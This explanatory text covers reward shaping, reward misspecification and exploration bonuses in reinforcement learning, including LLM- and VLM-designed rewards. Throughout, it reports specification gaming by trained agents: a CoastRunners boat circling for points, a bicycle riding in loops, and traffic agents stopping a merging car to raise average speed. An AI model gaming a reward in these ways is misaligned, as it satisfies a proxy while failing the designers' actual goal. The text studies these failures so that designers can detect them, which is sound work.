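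Researchers have made this mistake too. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning an action-dependent potential from a person's advice while the agent trains. They argued that the agent would have nothing to add back because the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent has to add back the current potential, which is no longer zero once training is under way. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. Their alternative biases the agent's choices towards the advice, without shaping rewards, and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

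An experiment in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that action-dependent potentials can reverse the effects of good and bad hints. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. One set of hints rewarded the actions of a policy known to be good, and another rewarded those of a policy known to be bad. When the hints were added directly to the reward, the good ones led to about 499 steps of balancing and the bad ones to 9. When they were used as action-dependent potentials, the good hints led to 9 steps and the bad ones to 500. The researchers attribute this to the potentials' dependence on actions, which the theorem does not cover. They also note that with a discount, an agent that keeps following the good hints receives a negative shaping reward each time.

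### Shaping as a better starting guess

Q-learning is a widely used algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping does nothing for such an agent that a different set of starting estimates could not do. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards and starts with all estimates at zero. Another receives only the original reward r but starts with every Q(s, a) equal to Φ(s). After a move, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

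r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

which is the same as

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is exactly the second agent's correction. The two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so agents that choose by comparing actions behave identically. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training. It is also less useful for a neural network, because its starting estimates are hard to set state by state.

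A good starting guess can still save a lot of time. In the 20-step corridor where a wrong move sends the agent back to the start, a random agent needs about 2.1 million steps to reach the goal. Suppose each cell has a potential of 0.05 for every step already completed, the goal has a potential of zero and γ is 0.99. The agent learns with α = 1, picks the action with the higher estimate and chooses at random when the two are equal. Every correct move earns a positive reward. A wrong move from any cell after the first lowers that move's estimate below zero, so the agent makes each of these mistakes at most once. It reaches the goal after about 126 steps on average. However, the designer had to know the order of the cells to set these potentials.

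With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the same potentials would give a negative shaping reward for correct moves in most of the second half of the corridor. When the potential is positive, an increase in it smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially. In their main grid experiments, γ was 0.95 and the potential grew by a factor of 32 over its full range. With those settings and a suitable constant offset, any improvement of more than about 1.5% of the range earns a positive shaping reward, however high the potential already is.

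### Getting the offset right

The shaping theorem concerns the best policy, but early in training the agent responds to how each reward compares with its current estimates. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if the total reward for the move is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. In the three-step corridor, with potentials equal to minus the distance and estimates starting at zero, pushing against the wall earns 0.3, so its estimate rises above that of the untried step forward. From then on, the agent will try the step forward only if it sometimes acts at random instead of taking the action with the higher estimate.

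Adding a constant to every potential except the goal's can fix this. Adding 3 gives the cells potentials of 0, 1 and 2, so pushing against the wall earns nothing. But the goal's potential has to stay at zero, so the last step earns 1 − 2 = −1, which penalises the agent for reaching the goal. Shrinking the potentials to 0, 0.3 and 0.6 solves both problems. The three steps then earn 0.27, 0.24 and 0.4, including the goal's own reward, and standing still in the first cell earns nothing. Müller and Kudenko derive the general limit that the potentials should lie between zero and the goal reward if the estimates start at zero and only the goal earns a reward.

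They also give a rule for the constant. If each ordinary step earns r, the designer should choose the constant that changes every shaping reward, except on the last move, by (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. They tested this by training Q-learning agents to cross a grid from corner to corner, with potentials based on the true distance to the goal. When only the goal earned a reward, the agents failed to learn the best route within 250,000 steps unless the constant matched their starting estimates.

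When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, agents using the matching constant learned very quickly in some runs and never learned in others. With γ at 0.95, the rule lowers the potentials by about 20. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, even when a time limit ends the episode, so any ending looks like a large gain. During training, this led some agents to keep returning to the place where the time limit had stopped them before.

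The rule also worked with neural networks, whose starting estimates can't be set exactly. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out of a valley, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and tried several constants, with ten training runs for each. Only two constants led to policies that reliably solved the task, and the one given by the rule produced the best results.

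### Why policy-gradient methods gain less

When a policy-gradient method weights the action at step t by the return that follows, the shaping rewards in that return add up to −Φ(sₜ), whatever the action. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues use this to prove that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged. Shaping adds −Φ(sₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) to the update, and this term averages to zero over the policy's actions because their probabilities always add up to 1. So if an agent almost never reaches the goal, its expected update is as small with shaping as without it.

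Shaping can still change the noise in the update. Suppose an agent makes one choice between right, which earns 1, and left, which earns 0, and that the policy is the logistic one from the earlier noise calculation, with both choices equally likely. If Φ is the potential of its only state, the gradient estimate is ½(1 − Φ) after going right and ½Φ after going left. The average is ¼ for any Φ, but the variance is not constant:

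| Potential of the starting state | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gradient estimate | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 9/16 |

A potential close to the average return removes noise, much as subtracting the average reward does. One that is too high adds noise, and here a potential of 2 makes the variance nine times as large.

The proof covers updates that use complete returns. Many algorithms also learn value estimates one step at a time, and shaping can help them in the same way it helps Q-learning. This may partly explain two conflicting results on Mountain Car. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues also used the car's speed as a potential, but with policy-gradient methods, and their agents scored 0.00. Agents that received the speed bonus directly scored 0.63. Müller and Kudenko's agents, which used a form of Q-learning, solved the task. The two experiments differed in other ways,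 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Long episodes and bonuses that have to be repaid

Some intermediate rewards are hard to write as a potential in advance. A novelty bonus, for example, depends on everything the agent has seen so far. Researchers have kept such bonuses from changing the best behaviour by subtracting them later in the episode. Because later rewards are discounted, the amount subtracted must grow with the delay. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first of 1,000 steps requires subtracting about 23,000 at the last.

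Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely scores without a novelty bonus. Agents whose bonuses were all cancelled at the end of the episode never scored a point. Agents whose bonuses were each cancelled one step later did score, but significantly less than agents with the ordinary bonus, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Another method gradually reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Its scores were good at first but fell as the bonus shrank.

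Forbes and colleagues' own method doesn't use the potential form. It uses the agent's value estimates to check whether the bonus would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse, and adjusts the bonus only where it would. The best version scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus, with 20 runs of each. The method's guarantee applies only once training has converged, and it depends on accurate value estimates, which the agent usually lacks early on.

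### What makes a good potential

Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best possible return from each state. In the three-step corridor, its values are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, with zero at the goal. With these potentials, every step towards the goal earns a total of exactly 0, counting the goal's own reward. Pushing against the wall earns −0.081, and a step back from the second cell earns −0.171. The agent could then find the best policy by looking one step ahead. But the agent is trying to learn the optimal value function, so in practice a designer has to use an approximation.

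Even this potential works well only if the agent's starting estimates suit it. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential for Q-learning agents on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or at −1 still had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked much better, and starting with slightly pessimistic estimates worked best.

There is little theory on how much time an approximate potential saves. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses a related method that uses the designer's knowledge to guide exploration without changing the reward. The designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state, and the true optimal value is at most βṼ(s). The agent gives each action an exploration bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ/√N, where N is the number of times it has tried the action. It also caps its own value estimates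 at βṼ(s).

The cap lets the agent ignore whole regions. In a maze, for example, the agent might start in the middle with the goal on the right. If β is 2 and Ṽ is 0.1 everywhere on the left, nothing there can be worth more than 0.2. If going right is actually worth 0.5, the agent's deliberately optimistic estimate for it stays at 0.5 or above, with high probability. Once the agent has turned left often enough to know where that leads, it stops doing so and never has to explore the left half.

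Gupta, Zhai and colleagues measure how much less reward the agent earns during training than the best policy would. Their upper limit on this shortfall is the sum of a part that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes and a part that grows faster, with the square root, but depends only on the states that couldn't be ruled out using the designer's values. This limit shows precisely how prior knowledge can save time, but it doesn't give a figure for potential-based shaping. They also note that practitioners rarely use pure potential-based shaping and usually prefer hand-written rewards that may change the best policy.

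### Potentials from vision-language models

Some researchers now try to automate writing the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model for this. Given two camera images of a robot and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer", the model predicts which image is closer to the goal.

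A smaller network learns from these judgements to give each image a score. If two images have scores x and y, the network predicts that the vision-language model chooses the first with probability eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ). The potential is the score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 0.9, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1. Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model judges 20 more pairs and the scoring network trains on the results. The program then recalculates the shaping rewards for all steps in the agent's memory. A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 judgements.

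The researchers tried this on seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs for each. They used small models, of 8 and 16 billion parameters, and many of the judgements were poor:

| Task | Correct judgements | Learning compared with the sparse reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a hand-written dense reward |
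| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time, so the judgements on the door and the drawer were no better than guesses. On the last four tasks in the table, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, although the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. The judgements were most accurate on the first three tasks, set in a simulated kitchen, but the agents learned these tasks more slowly and less reliably because exploration is harder in them.

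The researchers also trained agents that used a score learned from such judgements directly as an extra reward. These agents did about as well as those with the potential-based version on the window and the microwave. On the button, the burner and the light switch, the direct reward interfered with learning a good policy, while the potential-based version still helped.

To separate the effect of accuracy from the difficulty of the task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that gave correct judgements at a fixed rate. They did 20 training runs at each rate. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the judgements were correct. When fewer than half were correct, agents tended to do worse at first than those with only the sparse reward. Even when every judgement was wrong, agents eventually learned the task, because ordinary exploration still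 led them to the real reward. On a task where exploration alone almost never succeeds, an agent with a misleading potential might not recover in any practical amount of training.

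## Testing a hand-made dense reward for faults

Many hand-made rewards lack the potential form, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover them and the designer has to look for faults in other ways. Suppose the three-step corridor gives a bonus of 1 for each step forward and no penalty for steps back. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for the steps and 0.81 for the goal, a total of 3.52. Stepping back and forth between the first two cells forever earns rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The best policy earns slightly more, 5.74, by pacing next to the goal without ever reaching it. During training, the agent's return would rise towards 5.74, which would look like successful learning unless the designer also counted how often the agent reached the goal.

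### Loops that are worth more than finishing

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Ng, Harada and Russell, the agent was rewarded whenever it made progress towards the goal but not penalized for riding away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start, because part of every circle brought it closer to the goal.

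A reward that the designer didn't write, such as a game's built-in score, can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit, and it turned in a large circle, timed to hit each one as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming.

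A designer can look for profitable loops before training. If a loop takes k steps and the discounted rewards from one lap add up to L, going round it forever is worth L/(1 − γᵏ). The reward has a fault if this is more than the agent could earn by finishing from the same place. In the corridor, L is 1 and k is 2, which gives the 5.26 above. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each step back, L falls to 0.1 and the loop is worth 0.53.

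Whether the original reward passes depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5 and no penalty for steps back, it passes, because walking to the goal has a discounted return of 2, while pacing back and forth has at most 1.67. Pacing becomes the better policy when γ rises above about 0.78. A designer who changes the discount factor to help the agent learn therefore has to check the loops again.

To use this test, the designer has to know which states lead to which. That is easy in a corridor, but nobody could list every path a boat might take through a lagoon. Recorded runs help because the designer can search them for places the agent keeps returning to while collecting rewards. However, runs from an untrained agent may not include the loop it will later exploit.

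### Comparing good and bad behaviour

Another test is to write down some good and bad runs and check that the good ones have higher returns. Booth and colleagues studied designers who might have benefited from this test. Their study used the hungry-thirsty world, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

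Each reward function in this study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The function in the first row below rewards steps without hunger, which is exactly what the task metric counts. Two of the study's participants wrote the other functions.

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
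| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant A | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant B | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All 30 participants had experience with reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. They had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants used a shaped reward.

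The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it scored as well on the metric as the best policy for the sparse reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% passed. The rest failed to describe the task, even though people had to choose only four numbers for each function.

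Under Participant A's function, the best policy can be to drink forever and never go for food. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away, so an agent that sets out for it has only a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. If it gets thirsty on the way, it can't eat and loses 1 on every step back. If it arrives in time, it gains about 8.7 on average from eating before it gets thirsty, then loses 9 on the walk back. A round trip therefore loses reward on average. With the sparse reward, drinking earns nothing, so going for food is worthwhile even if the chance of eating is small.

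Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was compared with the others. Participant A, for instance, ranked being fed and not thirsty best, and being hungry and thirsty worst. That ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises a sum over many steps, and a mildly good state that it can stay in may add up to more than a very good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them, Participant B, warned that an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but B's own reward function still failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

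Either designer would have found the fault in their function by comparing the return of an agent that only drinks with the return of one that does the task. Participant B would have had to make the comparison with the food far from the water, because the function worked when the two were in adjacent corners.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. One is a comparison of this kind, which tests whether a drive that people agree is better than another also has the higher return. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. On each of the first three checks, most or all of the reward functions failed.

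The first check is whether the reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring its results. Knox and colleagues found such rewards in 13 of the 19 publications. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or steering straight, and one penalised it for changing lanes. These habits are sensible in ordinary traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

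Another check is to calculate how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile. Suppose a car gets 1 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return if the car crashes on one trip in 11, because 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0. A car that crashes on one trip in 12 therefore has a higher expected return than one that stays parked. For driving to be worthwhile only when the car crashes on less than one trip in a million, the penalty has to be about a million. The calculation helps because a penalty of −10 may look severe next to a reward of 1.

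These comparisons cover only the behaviour that the designer thinks of, and few people would have thought to include a run in which a burning boat circles a lagoon. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) studies the same problem in reward functions learned from data. Such a function can be accurate on the data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. The paper also proves that a low enough expected error limits this shortfall, but a designer with a few handwritten comparisons usually has no such guarantee.

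### Retraining with another algorithm

A reward function can describe the task correctly and still work well with only one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Designers often keep the algorithm fixed while they do this, so they may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm.

To measure this effect, the researchers gave each of the four numbers in the hungry-thirsty world's reward function one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained Q-learning agents on every function, ten times for each setting of the algorithm. They ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent fed over the whole of training, so a high rank required fast learning as well as good final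 behaviour.

The researchers repeated the ranking with other settings. They compared a smaller set of 107 functions that participants had written, using four algorithms. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order).

| What changed | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
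| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | −0.08 to 0.13 |

An agreement of 0.07 means that the better of two reward functions at one discount factor is also better at the other discount factor only about 54% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 further runs, one function led to about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 but about 13,000 with 0.99.

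Some of this is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, as it does in the corridor. Changing the learning rate can't do that, but it altered the rankings about as much. Random differences between runs also reduce the agreement, so the figures may exaggerate the effect of the settings. PPO and A2C may have agreed more than the other pairs because both are policy-gradient methods. For both, the best of the 107 functions was the sparse reward itself.

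Similarly, of 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a function that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers' threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at about four more fed steps out of 200, but some differences were much larger. With DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, one participant's earlier function gave about 28 fed steps per episode, while the submitted function gave about 0.2.

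Retraining with a second algorithm, preferably of a different kind, can show that a reward depends on the first one. But it won't expose a reward that describes the wrong task, since any competent algorithm trained on Participant A's function would learn to stay at the water. If both algorithms do badly, the reward may be wrong or just hard to learn from. The designer can find out which on a small version of the task by calculating the best policy exactly, as Booth and colleagues did, and checking what it does.

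### Tracking the task metric as agents improve

Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define one reward to state the problem and a separate training reward to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then plot both during training. If the training reward goes up while the other goes down, the agent has probably found a fault in the training reward.

A reward that passes this check with one agent may fail it with a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing an Atari game. They also defined a true reward for each task, which they used only to judge the results. They then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

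For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. In a hypothetical case with 20 cars, if 19 slow from 30 to 25 metres per second to let the last one merge at the same speed, the average is 25. If the last car stops and the rest continue at 30, the average is 28.5, even though one car never arrives.

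Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. One of the five failures, in the insulin task, is also open to dispute. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the researchers counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as the cost to the patient. A patient who could afford the insulin might have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

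Some reassuring signs are unreliable. Most of the faulty rewards were positively correlated with the true reward, both early in training and at the end, yet several of these still led to failures. One of the Atari rewards caused no problem as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell, which a designer who tested only network size would have missed.

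Sometimes the designer can't measure the true reward often enough to notice when it falls. Pan and colleagues tried to detect faulty agents without measuring it, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent known to be acceptable. They measured how often a detector gave a faulty agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do half the time. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, although some scored close to 90% on others.

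Later evidence on these abrupt changes is less direct. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes sharp transitions as a frequent result of differences between proxy and true rewards, but it cites a 2018 study of Atari agents that predates Pan and colleagues' experiments. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a more general result. It calls a pair of rewards unhackable if a policy change that increases one can never decrease the other. When the agent can use any policy, including random ones, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So for almost any proxy, some policy change increases the proxy reward and decreases the true one. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change, or that the damage will be large or sudden.

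The task metric can also be wrong, as it was for the simulated humanoids that scored well by rocking in place. Plotting the metric would not have revealed this, but watching the agents did.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models that write reward functions make mistakes similar to those of human designers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this mainly on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a description of each task and wrote a function that added intermediate rewards.

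The researchers identified two common faults and a rarer one. The most damaging, which they call reward flooding, was giving small rewards at every step. One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each forward action, and the agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always moved forward could collect discounted rewards totaling 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

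The other common fault was that the model misunderstood the program that ran the environment, for example by confusing the codes for turning and moving. These errors disappeared when the researchers gave the model a complete description of the actions and available data. Occasionally the added rewards were too small to help.

To repair the functions, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and measured its success rate and average reward. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program sent the language model a warning that the agent might be collecting rewards without completing the task. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the warning was that the added rewards might be too weak. The model then revised its function, up to three times.

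In one DoorKey run, the first function rewarded the agent once for picking up the key and once for opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door. The agent succeeded 29% of the time. The model removed the repeated reward, and after further revisions and full training the success rate reached 99%. A one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best, but the agent can't collect it again by repeating the same actions.

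Wang and colleagues compared the results with those of agents that had only the sparse reward and agents with rewards written by people. Each figure is an average over ten runs:

| Task | Sparse reward only | Model's first function | After revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
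| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Diagnosing faults accounts for only part of the improvement from the first function to the last. The instructions for revising a function also included a general list of common mistakes, which the model didn't have when it wrote the first one. When the model received the success rate and average reward but neither the list nor the specific warnings, its revised functions reached only 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list, but not the warnings, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%.

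In a stricter comparison, the model had the full description and the same general advice from the start. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Revisions changed the average success rate by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In an alternative procedure, Haiku wrote two functions and revised the better one twice using only the measured results, and the best of the four was kept. With the same amount of training, this procedure had higher average success rates than the specific warnings on both tasks, although the differences could have been due to chance. A designer may therefore gain more from a good initial description and several candidates than from elaborate diagnosis.

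The automatic warnings also caused some harm. When the researchers turned off the warning about collecting rewards without success, agents on KeyCorridor improved from 71% to 100%, though there were only three runs with the warning and three without. The problem was clearer on two simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero every time, so it kept warning the language model about a fault that didn't exist, and the model removed useful parts of its reward function. On one of them, Hopper, agents trained with the revised functions earned an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the environment's own dense reward for the same total number of episodes.

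On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents with only the sparse reward had the highest average success rates. BlockedUnlockPickup was too hard for all the methods. The agent has to move a ball out of the way, find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Even with rewards for the intermediate steps, it succeeded in less than 1% of episodes.

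## Finding rare rewards by exploration, relabelled goals and easier starts

A hand-written dense reward may be faulty, and on a hard enough task it may not help much. The designer can instead keep the sparse reward and make it easier to find, for example by giving the agent a bonus for going somewhere new. The agent can also learn from a failed attempt as if the place it reached had been its goal. Or it can start so close to the goal that it sometimes succeeds even before any training.

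### Bonuses for rarely visited states

The simplest exploration bonus depends on how often the agent has done something before. If N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s, including this one, the bonus is

β / √N(s, a)

where β sets the size. The agent trains on the sum of this bonus and the original reward. With β = 1, the first try of an action earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. The uncertainty of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable.

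Suppose an agent in the 20-step corridor with costly mistakes remembers where each move led and always heads for a move it hasn't tried. It makes each of the 20 wrong moves at most once, so it reaches the goal within 230 steps, compared with about 2.1 million for a random agent. Unlike setting potentials for this corridor, this method doesn't require the designer to know the order of the cells.

However, the agent has to recognise a cell when it returns. In a video game, exactly the same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every screen looks new and the bonus no longer guides the agent. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the counts with pseudo-counts. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability. If a screen has probability ρ before the model learns from it and ρ′ immediately afterwards, its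 pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar screen barely changes the model, so ρ′ − ρ is small and the pseudo-count is large. If the model only records frequencies, the formula gives the true count. For example, if a screen has made up 2 of 100 observations, ρ is 2/100, ρ′ is 3/101 and N̂ is exactly 2. A model that generalises can also give a high pseudo-count to a screen the agent has never seen, if it resembles many the agent has seen.

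With Bellemare and colleagues' settings, a completely new screen earned a bonus of 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05. They tested a standard learning algorithm on 60 Atari games. It failed to score at least 50% better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

### Bonuses for surprise

A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that it failed to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, compute it with two networks. One network looks at the screens before and after a move and guesses which action the agent took. To do this, it learns to summarise each screen s as a list of features, φ(s), that help to identify actions. The other network takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is the size of the error:

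(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η sets the scale. Both networks train on what the agent sees, so the error shrinks in familiar places and the agent gets more reward by going to unfamiliar ones.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only external reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent always started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it solved the task in every run with the bonus and in none without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus succeeded in two of three runs. When they replaced the bonus with random numbers in the 270-step version, no agent reached the vest. This suggests that the agents needed the information in the bonus, not just a noisier reward.

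Curiosity can't guide an agent past an obstacle that it almost never crosses by chance, because the agent gets no bonus for anything on the other side until it has crossed. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone got more than 30% of the way through the first level, then came to a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

### Why noise can hold an agent's attention

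The curiosity bonus should fade as the agent's predictions improve, but some things never become predictable. Suppose a screen in the first cell of the three-step corridor shows the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. If the bonus equals the squared error and γ is 0.9, watching the screen forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. Once the agent can predict the rest of the corridor, walking to the goal is worth only 0.81, so the agent does better by staying at the screen.

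Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching television static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a literal version, in which researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

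The features that Pathak and colleagues use give some protection. Their agent still solved the 270-step maze when white noise covered 40% of its view, because the noise doesn't help identify the agent's actions and the features can leave it out. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this protection fails if the agent has a remote control. The picture on the television then helps identify the agent's action, but the agent still can't predict the next channel.

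The same paper traces the first proposed remedy to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, which rewarded the agent for improving its predictions. If the error is e before a new observation and e′ after the agent has learned from it, the bonus is e − e′. The error for the coin stays at ¼, so watching it earns no bonus. But measuring this improvement takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

### Montezuma's Revenge

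In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero on average. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

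Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a different prediction problem. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x), and a second network learns to reproduce them. The bonus is the error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which is high for screens unlike those the second network has trained on. The correct answer depends only on the current screen, so the agent never has to predict a random event. The table compares this bonus with the error in predicting the next observation and with no bonus at all:

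| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Error in predicting the random network | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

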